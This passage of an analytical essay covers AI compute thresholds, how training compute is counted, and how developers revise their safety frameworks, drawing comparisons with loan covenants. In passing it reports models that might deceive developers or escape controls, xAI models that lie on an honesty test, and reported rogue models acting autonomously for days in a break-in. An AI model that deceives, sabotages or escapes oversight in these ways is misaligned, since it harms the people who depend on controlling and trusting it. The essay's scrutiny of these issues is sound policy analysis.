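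On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These penalties apply only to developers that neglect their duties, so one that intends to comply would bear only the cost of compliance if it crossed the threshold.

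California's threshold is ten times higher. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (Senate Bill 53) took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. All of them must publish information about new models and report serious safety incidents, but only those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500m in the previous calendar year must also publish a safety framework. A start-up with rich investors and few customers can therefore train a very large model without facing the heaviest duties. An established company would have little reason to give up sales to stay below the revenue threshold, because it would lose far more in revenue than it would spend on the framework.

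In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap*. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so California's threshold stands unless a court or Congress removes it. An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required developers above a federal threshold of 10²⁶ operations to report to the government, until President Trump revoked the order on taking office.

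Fixed compute thresholds cover more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) puts the number of public models above 10²⁵ FLOP at about 30 in April 2025, with two above 10²⁶. It projects between 103 and 306 models above the lower threshold by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above the higher one. France and Germany have pushed for a higher European threshold to ease the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). The European Commission can raise the threshold without new legislation. It listed a review among its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*), but had not committed to a change by April 2026 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

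### How to count the operations

There is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. The EU counts more, and the European Commission (2025) explained what to count in its guidelines for providers. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but they set out how the Commission intends to enforce the law.

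A provider may estimate its compute from the hardware:

C = N·L·H·U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they run, H is the most operations a chip can do per second, and U is the share of that maximum the chip achieves. With 10,000 chips that can each do 989 trillion operations per second, running at half their maximum, a developer reaches 10²⁵ FLOP in about 23 days.

It may instead work from the design of the model. For most large language models,

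C ≈ 6·P·D,

where P is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and another four to work out how to correct it.

The estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%. A provider that reports 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP may therefore have a model just over the threshold, since 30% more than that is slightly above 10²⁵. Under the guidelines, a provider is expected to use its best judgment and record its assumptions, so it isn't free to choose the lowest defensible number, but a regulator would find it hard to show that it had.

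### One project on both sides of the line

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens. Pre-training takes 6 × 100 billion × 12 trillion = 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning, which then adapts the model to particular tasks and ways of answering, takes another 0.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

One trillion of the 12 trillion tokens are synthetic data, meaning text that another model wrote. The developer used one of its older models, with 200 billion parameters, as the "teacher". The teacher generated 5 trillion tokens, and the developer kept the best fifth and published none of it. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating the text took 2 × 200 billion × 5 trillion = 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training the teacher had taken 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Abandoned early runs of the new model took another 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

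| What the count includes | Added (10²⁴ FLOP) | Running total | Against the EU threshold of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run | 7.2 | 7.2 | Below |
| Fine-tuning | 0.9 | 8.1 | Below |
| Synthetic text the developer kept | 0.4 | 8.5 | Below |
| Synthetic text it threw away | 1.6 | 10.1 | Above |
| Abandoned runs | 1.5 | 11.6 | Above |
| Training the teacher | 9.0 | 20.6 | Above |

Under the Commission's guidelines, the fourth total, 10.1, applies, so the model is 1% above the threshold. The guidelines count rejected text because the developer had to generate it to find the best of the text. They don't count the compute used to train a teacher model or to run experiments that helped only by teaching the staff something. An abandoned run would count if the developer had started the final run from its weights. The guidelines are less clear about a developer that trains three complete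 versions and releases the best, because the two rejected versions are a lot like rejected text but also like experiments.

This developer could get back under the threshold without changing the model. Compute spent on synthetic data doesn't count if the data are public, so publishing the text would bring the total down to 8.1, though competitors could then use it. The developer could also claim that a trillion of the rejected tokens came from a failed experiment, which would bring the total to 9.7. That figure would be correct if the experiment had really failed. Otherwise, the developer would be acting like the borrower who relabels ordinary wages as restructuring costs.

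California's definition covers the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications. It doesn't mention synthetic data or teacher models. If everything in the example were ten times larger, the developer could count 8.1 × 10²⁵ under California's definition, below the state's threshold, while the EU's method would give 1.01 × 10²⁶.

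### More ability from less counted compute

A developer can also build a more capable model without a matching rise in the compute that the law counts. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four ways to do this: fine-tuning, reusing earlier models, expanding a model, and using more compute when people run it. The paper predates the Commission's guidelines, which have since settled some of its questions.

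Fine-tuning was a gap mainly in the American order of 2023, which didn't say whether fine-tuning compute counted. The EU counts it. Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting it only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, so that regulators needn't track thousands of small adjustments. They get this figure from a formula that relates a model's errors to its compute. The smallest improvement that can be distinguished from chance is a 2% reduction in errors, which takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times the compute, or 14.4% more. The proposal would create a second threshold to stay under. A developer could pre-train a model with 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and add 14% in fine-tuning, and the total of 11.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would still count as 9.9 × 10²⁴.

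The Commission does have such a rule for a company that modifies someone else's model. The company generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as training the original model did.

Model expansion means adding untrained parameters to a trained model and then training the larger version. It takes between 20% and 76% less compute than training from scratch, depending on the method. The guidelines now count the compute used to train the smaller model toward the total, so a developer can't exclude it by calling the expansion a new project. But if expansion does save compute, the full total can stay below the threshold even when the finished model is as capable as one above it. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest lowering the EU threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or even to 2 × 10²⁴.

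Reusing a model is harder to deal with. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher", and Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and similar techniques can cut training compute by up to ten times. That looks like the upper end, since some of their examples show only that the student has fewer parameters than the teacher, not that it is as good. In the direct comparison they present, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction.

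Pistillo and Villalobos also note that a developer could train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell only a student below the threshold. The guidelines leave this gap open because they exclude the teacher's training from the student's total. The teacher might still be subject to the law, because the Commission says a model is on the market if a company uses it in internal processes essential for a product it offers to others. It is debatable whether training a student counts as such a process. They would apply the full duties to any student whose teacher was above the threshold, or lower the student's threshold tenfold.

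The last gap is inference, the computing a model does each time it answers, which doesn't count towards the EU threshold. A model can use more inference compute by writing many draft answers and choosing the best, or by reasoning for longer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that, up to a point, using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute can replace about 99% of the training compute.

Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would normally use 10¹¹ operations per token but instead uses 10¹⁴. On their estimate, it might match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. The larger model would use about 10¹² operations per token, because inference compute grows roughly with the square root of training compute. The smaller model therefore saves 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations in training but uses 9.9 × 10¹³ more for every token, which cancels the saving after a trillion tokens. A popular service would reach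 that total quickly, so avoiding regulation this way would increase its overall compute use. Someone who needs only a few very good answers would still use far less compute overall than by training the larger model.

Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* argues that OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before they answer, would probably have fallen outside SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. This is a good argument that compute is an unreliable measure of ability. But customers will pay for better answers with or without such a law, so the example isn't evidence that OpenAI was trying to avoid the threshold.

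### Counting rules that leave less room

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for laws of this kind. The first is to count all the compute the developer uses for the project, including compute for teacher models, data preparation and discarded versions. In the example above, the total would be at least 20.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

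Casper and colleagues give the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported direct costs of less than $6m for its V3 model. That figure left out the cost of training R1, another DeepSeek model from which V3 had partly learned. DeepSeek published the figure in a technical report, not a regulatory filing, so the example shows how much a narrow count can leave out but doesn't show that the company was avoiding a law. Casper and colleagues also criticize the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for recommending that developers leave discarded branches and repeated calculations out of their compute counts. The Commission's rules are somewhere between the two positions.

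Counting all the compute has a drawback when several models share a teacher. If the developer in the example used its teacher for ten small students, each student's count would start at 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP before its own training, and even modest students would cross the threshold. Casper and colleagues accept that regulating many similar models separately may be wasteful, and mention regulating the developer or the whole family of models instead.

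Two of the principles are exemptions. Developers wouldn't count the compute used to make open models and data that they get free from others, because anyone can use these and their history is often unknown. A developer might exploit this by openly releasing a half-finished model and then building on it. Casper and colleagues suggest still counting anything the developer released in the six months or so before the project began. That would also stop the developer in the example from publishing its synthetic text to get under the threshold, unless it waited.

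Developers could also exclude the compute used for work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. Otherwise a model close to the threshold might go over it because of safety work. But much safety work also makes a model more useful, so the developer would have to justify each exemption in writing.

This is part of a wider requirement for itemised reports that an auditor can check. Developers could use estimates where exact figures are unavailable, provided that they explain them in the report. The count would still involve judgment, but the auditor could see where a developer had used it, much as a lender can see each cost that a borrower adds back to EBITDA.

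Casper and colleagues also want separate thresholds for compute and money, with either one enough to trigger the duties, because a developer can exchange one for the other. For example, it can pay people to write text instead of using a lot of compute to generate it more cheaply with a model. SB 1047 mostly did the opposite. A new model had to exceed both 10²⁶ operations and $100m in cost, so a developer could have avoided the duties by staying below either. California's present law likewise applies its heaviest duties only to developers with both a large model and a large revenue, which protects small companies but gives developers another way to avoid those duties.

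The last principle is to revise the thresholds and the counting rules regularly. This would keep the law in line with the technology, but it would also give companies more chances to lobby for a higher threshold.

### Splitting the work across providers

Most developers rent at least some of their computing, so a regulator could ask cloud companies to report very large jobs. A developer might then split one training run into smaller jobs with different providers, each too small to report. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) compare this to breaking up a large bank transfer so that the bank doesn't have to report it.

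Splitting a training run across sites or providers doesn't change a developer's obligations under the EU threshold, because the law counts all the compute used to make a model, wherever the machines are. Splitting can only hide the total or avoid a rule that applies to each provider separately. It is therefore more like under-reporting headcount than hiring fewer people.

Seferis and Fist argue that regulators could probably detect a large training run that has been split into pieces to stay under a threshold. Fewer than ten companies can host training on this scale, and they already record what hardware each customer uses and for how long. If they also checked their customers' identities and reported large jobs to a central body, that body could look for pieces of the same run. The aim is to make secret training take so long, three years or more, that the model is out of date when finished.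 The argument is theoretical and depends on cooperation between governments that doesn't exist yet. Cloud companies' records also reveal little about a developer that owns its data centres.

Developers may train a model in several places for ordinary reasons. One site may not have enough electricity, and large companies already have facilities across the country. Hyperdimensional, which criticizes compute thresholds, predicts that they will encourage developers to split training, but expresses little concern about the leading companies doing so.

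### Do AI models bunch below the thresholds?

None of these studies tests for bunching. Kumar and Manning come closest, but they count the models above each threshold and don't check whether too many are just below it. Their counts therefore give no evidence either way about whether developers stop short of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers had crossed the lower threshold many times by April 2025, but its duties didn't begin to apply until that August.

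The bunching estimator used for French firms needs thousands of observations, but there are very few large AI models. Suppose researchers had compute figures for 64 models, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP, and sorted them into 16 bins of four. Each bin's upper limit would be about a third higher than the previous one's. If two of the four models in the bin just above 10²⁵ had moved to the bin just below, the upper bin would hold two models and the lower bin six. The formula used on covenant slack gives a standardised difference of only about −1.5 for the shortage in the upper bin, which could easily be chance. The test would detect the shortage only if at least three of the four models had moved.

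This also assumes that the figures are exact. Many developers don't publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it from the hardware, the training time, or the model's performance. If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP might appear anywhere from 4.5 × 10²⁴ to 1.8 × 10²⁵. A cluster just below the threshold would spread over about five bins. Database errors hid the break in covenant ratios in the same way. People making rough estimates may also write down 10²⁵ because it is a round number.

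Kumar and Manning used a database from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the training compute of notable models. It includes models that are widely cited, expensive, popular, historically important or the best at something. Models far smaller than the leading ones are more likely to be missing, which lowers the count below a threshold and could hide bunching there. Kumar and Manning also found it unclear which standard curve, if any, fits the distribution of training compute. Without one, it's hard to know how many models to expect just below 10²⁵.

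A drop in one developer's training compute is also weak evidence that it is avoiding a threshold. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, President Biden's order was no longer in force and California's law was still a bill. In Europe, using less compute would have helped only if the total fell below 10²⁵ FLOP, which is unlikely for a leading model of that year. A developer may prefer a smaller model because it is cheaper to run for millions of users, or because extra reinforcement learning improves it more than extra pre-training would.

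Smaller developers probably have more reason than the leading ones to stop just short of a threshold. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that the compute used to train notable models grew four to five times a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, a company that stayed just below 10²⁵ FLOP would be using a tenth of its competitors' compute after about a year and a half. A smaller company that had planned to use 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would give up much less by cutting its training compute by a tenth.

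The Commission is better placed than outside researchers to find out whether developers keep models just below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Providers of general-purpose models must record the computing resources they use and share those records on request, including for many models below the threshold, although some open-source models are exempt. The Commission could use these records to compare developers' own figures on both sides of the threshold. If it raises the threshold, it could also check whether developers who used to stop just below the old one start to exceed it.

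## Writing and rewriting what counts as crossing

The European Commission wrote the rules for counting training compute, and AI developers have to work within them. A borrower helps write its covenant before signing the loan and can ask the lender to change it later. AI developers have more freedom with their own safety frameworks, which they write themselves and can revise without anyone else's consent.

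A revision can move the threshold or change what happens when a party crosses it. A borrower with a ratio of 3.65 and a limit of 3.5 would benefit from a new limit of 3.75, but also from a clause removing the lender's right to demand repayment. Outsiders can easily overlook a change to the lender's rights because the metric and the limit stay the same.

### What a borrower may add back to EBITDA

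Add-backs are costs that a loan contract lets the borrower ignore when it calculates EBITDA. The name comes from adding them back to a figure that already deducted them. Some are costs the borrower doesn't expect to repeat, such as closing a factory or settling a lawsuit. Others, such as paying staff in shares, don't use cash. Some contracts also let the borrower count savings it expects but hasn't made yet.

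The firm in the earlier example owes $350m and has EBITDA of $96m, which is $4m less than it needs to meet a debt-to-EBITDA limit of 3.5. Suppose it spent $4m this year on closing a warehouse, and its contract lists such costs as an add-back. Its EBITDA under the contract is then $100m, so its ratio is 3.5 and it does not breach the limit. Unlike a firm that relabels ordinary wages as restructuring costs, this firm did close a warehouse, and the lender had agreed to ignore the cost.

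Expected savings are more doubtful. Suppose instead that the firm merges two offices in December and expects this to save $4m a year. If the contract lets it count a full year of savings immediately, its EBITDA is again $100m, though it hasn't saved anything yet. Next year the merger saves only $1m, so EBITDA is $97m and the ratio is about 3.61, which would normally be a violation. But if the contract gives the firm two years to achieve the savings, it can still count the missing $3m and report $100m again.

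Some contracts cap add-backs at a share of EBITDA. With a cap of 20%, the firm could add up to $19.2m to its $96m and report $115.2m, a ratio of 3.04. In general, a stated limit of L with a cap of s allows a ratio on ordinary EBITDA of up to L × (1 + s), so the contract's limit of 3.5 is effectively 3.5 × 1.2 = 4.2. If the cap is instead 20% of EBITDA after the add-backs, the firm can report up to $96m/0.8 = $120m, and the effective limit is L/(1 − s) = 3.5/0.8, or about 4.4.

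Researchers have found evidence both that add-backs improve the metric and that they weaken it. *Direct Evidence on the Informational Properties of Earnings in Loan Contracts* found that the earnings measure in covenants predicts a firm's cash flow significantly better than earnings under ordinary accounting rules. Lenders care about future cash flow, so this suggests the adjustments mostly remove noise.

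Faria-e-Castro, Gopalan and colleagues (2021) reached a less favourable conclusion in *EBITDA Add-backs in Debt Contracting*, which studies the effects of guidance that American bank regulators issued in 2013 on lending to heavily indebted companies. The guidance warned that debt above six times EBITDA would raise concerns in most industries, so both banks and borrowers could gain from a generous definition of EBITDA. The researchers argue that the guidance led to more add-backs, unrelated to the condition of particular borrowers, and that these add-backs made late payment, default and rating downgrades more likely.

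Both findings may be right. Leaving out the cost of a closed factory probably improves a forecast, while the extra add-backs that appeared after 2013 may have been optimistic. *EBITDA Add-backs in Debt Contracting* also reports that banks that arranged loans with more add-backs were more likely to sell part of their own share. A lender's consent to a definition is less reassuring if the lender plans to sell the loan.

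Clauses that forbid a borrower to do something have similar exceptions. *Weak Credit Covenants* examined 1,240 credit agreements and found that exceptions and allowances were as common as the prohibitions they qualified. After the clothing retailer J.Crew used such exceptions in a 2017 restructuring, loan prices across the market changed in response. The exceptions were already in the contracts, so some lenders had apparently not expected borrowers to use them that way.

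### Amending the limit before a violation

Managers can also ask the lender to raise the limit. If the firm with $350m of debt gets a new limit of 3.75 in September, its ratio of 3.65 in December is no longer a violation, and its EBITDA could fall to $93.3m without breaching the limit. The lender will probably want to see the forecast first, and may charge a fee or a higher interest rate.

Luneva (2025), in *Explaining Debt Covenant Amendments*, collected covenant amendments by hand from the contracts of a random sample of American companies. The study counts only lasting amendments, not waivers, which suspend a covenant briefly. Luneva notes that earlier work, including Roberts (2015) and Nikolaev (2018), had treated the two together. About 28.9% of the loans amended a financial covenant at least once, and about 70% of the amendments came within a year of signing. In 42.6% of cases the borrower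 had not violated any covenant. Amendments were also more likely to tighten a covenant than to loosen it.

The 42.6% figure is easy to misread because a request like the one in September would count as an amendment without a violation, even though its only purpose was to prevent one. The frequency of tightening is better evidence that amendments aren't mainly a way to rescue borrowers. But this may not hold close to the limit. In the hand-collected ratios discussed earlier, changes to the limit within the last quarter accounted for about half of all avoided and actual violations.

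Lenders and borrowers have good reason to allow amendments, because a covenant is a crude guide to who should be in control. In Luneva's model, a covenant can take control from a manager who should keep it, or leave control with a manager when the lender should step in. Luneva estimates that covenants that never produced one of these errors would produce the other about 31% of the time.

After signing, the lender and the firm learn things they could not have put in the contract. For example, the $350m firm may be short because a flood closed its main warehouse for a month. The lender can see that the business is sound, and a violation would give it control it doesn't need. Luneva estimates that amending the limit costs about 1.9% of the average cost of having the wrong party in control. A separate estimate for an average firm puts the amendment at $4.0m and having the wrong party in control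 at $136.4m.

In this model, a surprise leads to an amendment, whether the firm was healthy or not. This fits Roberts's finding, confirmed by Luneva, that neither a firm's profitability nor its share returns predict whether it will amend a covenant. The overall benefit of the option to amend is modest, saving about 2.3% of the cost of misplaced control.

Luneva's model assumes that the borrower and lender choose whatever change minimises their combined losses. It can therefore estimate how much such amendments are worth, but it can't show how many real amendments had that purpose. The assumption is reasonable for loans, because the lender stands to lose from a bad change and has to sign it. It is much harder to justify for a safety framework, where the company the rule restricts also approves the change.

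### GPT-5.3-Codex and the words "in conjunction with"

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first coding model it treated as High for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards, the model was the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its cyber tests. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High but could not rule it out, so it applied the safeguards against misuse by customers.

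A few days later, a watchdog group called the Midas Project claimed that some of the required safeguards against misalignment, in which the model itself might deceive its developers or sabotage their research, were missing. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains that this was also a legal matter because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and forbids misleading statements about whether they have done so.

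The dispute is about one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The table has separate columns for the risks and safeguards at each capability threshold. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the risk column, where they introduce the danger that a model with both cyber skills and long-range autonomy could escape OpenAI's controls. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without a person directing it.

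| | Framework, April 2025 | System card, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When OpenAI needs safeguards against misalignment | The model is High for cybersecurity and in large-scale internal use | The model is High for cybersecurity and also has long-range autonomy |
| Where long-range autonomy appears | In the description of the risk | In the condition for the safeguards |
| How OpenAI judges it | It is a research category, with no test or score specified | Proxy tests, because robust ones don't exist yet |

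In the system card, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs together with long-range autonomy, and it promised to clarify this in future versions. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, that internal experts had confirmed this, and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law.

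The safeguards column favours the Midas Project's reading, because it contains no condition about autonomy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him, but he was commenting after the dispute had begun. A more useful outside reading is *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, when nobody knew which model the rule would affect. It summarised the rule as "probably" requiring misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. The summary has no condition about autonomy, although the word "probably" suggests some uncertainty about the rule.

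Another part of the framework makes OpenAI's account of what it intended plausible, even though the safeguards column doesn't state the condition. In a separate table of research categories, the row on long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in any tracked area. It would be odd to put that rule there unless OpenAI meant it for autonomous models.

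The framework also lets OpenAI defend a deployment by arguing that the model can't carry out harmful tasks autonomously, so autonomy matters on either reading, but the burden of proof differs. If the safeguards are mandatory, OpenAI has to make that argument in a report, with evidence, and its Safety Advisory Group has to assess it. If they apply only to autonomous models, OpenAI doesn't have to write the report until it has concluded that the model is autonomous.

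OpenAI treated uncertainty about cybersecurity and about autonomy in opposite ways. It classed the model as High for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that level of capability, but it treated long-range autonomy as absent because it had no evidence of it, while admitting that it lacked robust tests. The test results it did have were mixed. OpenAI wrote that the model's results in simulated networks suggested improved long-horizon autonomy, and a US government testing centre found that the model was still making progress after tens of hours of analysis. But the security firm Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage cyber operations.

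OpenAI changed, or by its own account clarified, one consequence of crossing the High threshold. That consequence now applied only if the model also met a second condition, which OpenAI had no settled way to measure. OpenAI did not move the threshold itself in this case, and it applied the classification early. Before April 2025, long-range autonomy had been part of a tracked category called Model Autonomy. OpenAI made it a research category in that month's revision because it considered the work on the risk too immature.

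Under the stricter reading, OpenAI might have had to limit internal use of the model or build faster monitoring. It was already monitoring its staff's use of Codex, but only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not have been adequate for a report on internal deployment. The monitoring that Constantin described in August had an overhead of about 20% of compute, which gives a rough idea of what stronger protection can require. OpenAI may therefore have had a strong motive to avoid the stricter reading. That is a reason to examine its decision closely, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI misread its own rule on purpose.

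The break-in at Hugging Face in July made the question more pressing. The models involved reportedly worked on their own for days, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project argued that they clearly had long-range autonomy, so the safeguards should apply even on OpenAI's reading. OpenAI told Nolan that it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers. By November it was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools, according to its account of how it manages risk.

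### Which models and which documents the rules cover

A developer can also argue that a rule doesn't apply to a particular model. Gallagher gives an example in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, which campaigns on these issues. In August 2025, the AI company xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding.

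xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but it must be a rate of lying if the model was just below the threshold, as the article says.) A score one point inside a limit looks like the work of a developer that was aiming for the limit. However, one model can't show bunching, and xAI may simply have trained the model to lie less, which was the purpose of the rule.

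The second example is Google, whose framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that reasons for longer. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations covered it. The spokesperson added that Google had done further evaluations and found it safe to launch.

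A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects from the dates and scores that Deep Think had been running on the new model. A model can also score much better when it uses more computing to answer, so Google's first explanation may have been accurate. But the rule refers to performance, and a rise from 31.1% to 84.6% seems material whichever model produced it.

A developer may even be able to choose which document it uses to comply with the law. Gallagher reports that shortly before Senate Bill 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. The framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while Anthropic's more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. OpenAI also has a separate document for its regulatory duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

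Unlike the two headcounts that some French firms reported, Anthropic's two documents are both public, so the difference between them isn't hidden. But California's power to enforce a developer's promises does little if the enforceable ones are vague. In October 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discussed a similar complaint by Calvin that the compliance framework had no binding provisions on internal deployment. It reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made, including supporting Senate Bill 53 and delaying a model called Mythos. These are evidence of good intentions in general, but they don't make the compliance framework stricter.

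### Revisions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy often enough to allow a comparison over time. The first version, from September 2023, paired levels of capability with levels of protection, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Version 2.1 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), dated 31 March 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split the threshold for AI research into two, one for full automation of entry-level research and one for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

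Version 2.2, which took effect six weeks later, on 14 May, kept the same thresholds but required models that crossed certain ones to be protected against fewer people. Those models need the ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to stop outsiders and some insiders from stealing them. According to Anthropic's public log of changes, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" until then. The revision extended the exclusion to other insiders.

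Eight days later, on 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3. The timing is suspicious because the company must have known by then roughly what security it could offer. But the change could also be innocent. Stopping a skilled employee who needs access to a model for work is far harder than stopping an outsider, and drafters may not notice such a problem until they try to apply the standard. The change would be avoidance only if Anthropic could not have met the older wording and edited it for that reason, and the dates alone are not enough to establish that. Anthropic also applied ASL-3 as a precaution, before establishing that the model had crossed the threshold, so it accepted the new duties earlier than it had to.

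Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, went much further. Earlier versions, including the May edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. Gallagher reports that version 3.0 dropped the central promise to pause development if the company could not meet its safety standards. In its place, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a roadmap for safety work, regular risk reports and rules for external review. When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

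Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a more revealing reason. According to Gallagher, he said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing a threshold could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown while competitors carried on. Karnofsky also said he didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure. His statement is good evidence of the motive because he knew the policy from the inside, but it doesn't show that the company acted on it.

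In terms of the earlier covenant model, version 3.0 reduced K, the loss that follows a crossing. A developer with less to lose has less reason to keep its measurements short of the threshold, so its test results may become more trustworthy. But an honest result then triggers fewer protections. Lenders face the same tradeoff, because a covenant whose violation had no consequences would give borrowers no reason to manage their ratios but would also give lenders no power.

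External review could make up for some of what the policy lost. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* notes that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, questioned the method of a risk report but agreed that the risk was low. An outside reviewer can publicly criticise a weak argument, but it has less power than a lender has after a violation.

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 2 April 2026, and the policy had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automating AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. One way to judge such a change is to check whether any model that met the old wording fails to meet the new one.

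In November 2026, Anthropic also raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training its next generation of models, and postponed the start of training from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the delay was at least six weeks and that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay was a real sacrifice, because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart.

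### The trigger in the AGI clause

The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft didn't specify which "economically valuable work" counted, or how to prove that a system outperformed humans at it. The October 2025 revision gave the decision to the expert panel, but the companies' joint statement gave the panel no test to apply. The companies dropped the clause in April 2026.

### Telling a correction from avoidance

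The best evidence that a change is a correction is the informed consent of someone a bad change would hurt. A lender who has seen the forecast and still raises the limit to 3.75 presumably believes that the managers should stay in control. The AGI clause had similar protection, since each company had to accept the other's terms. When OpenAI or Anthropic revises its framework, the people most exposed to a mistake don't take part in the decision. A safety committee or a board is a better approver than the team that wants to release the model, but its members still work for the company or oversee it.

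Timing therefore matters more for a safety framework than for a loan. Luneva's lender and borrower amend the loan terms because they have learned something, so both may want an amendment after bad news. A developer amending its framework alone can use bad test results to see which wording its model would fail. It has less opportunity to fit the rule to the model if it changes the rule before it has any test results.

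A framework can also state in advance when the company may relax it. Under its framework, OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that OpenAI announces the change, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the competitor. OpenAI would still judge for itself whether it had met these conditions, but it would have to change the text to invent new ones after seeing the results.

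Revising a threshold late isn't always a bad sign. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to revise its framework before any model reached Critical. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still preparing the new version in August 2026, when it already suspected that Astra might be at that level. OpenAI could have tried to change the definition to exclude Astra, but two weeks later it declared that the model had crossed the threshold.

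The direction of a single change means little, because a rule can start out too strict as easily as too loose. A series of changes is more informative. If honest corrections were equally likely to go either way, the chance that five in a row would loosen the rules would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. But honest corrections may be more likely to loosen the rules, because the people who wrote the first frameworks had little experience applying them and may have been too cautious. Counting changes also gives an edit to a footnote the same weight as the removal of a promise to pause.

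| Change | What it altered | Who approved it | Timing | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan limit raised from 3.5 to 3.75 | Threshold | Borrower and lender | Both expect a breach | Looser |
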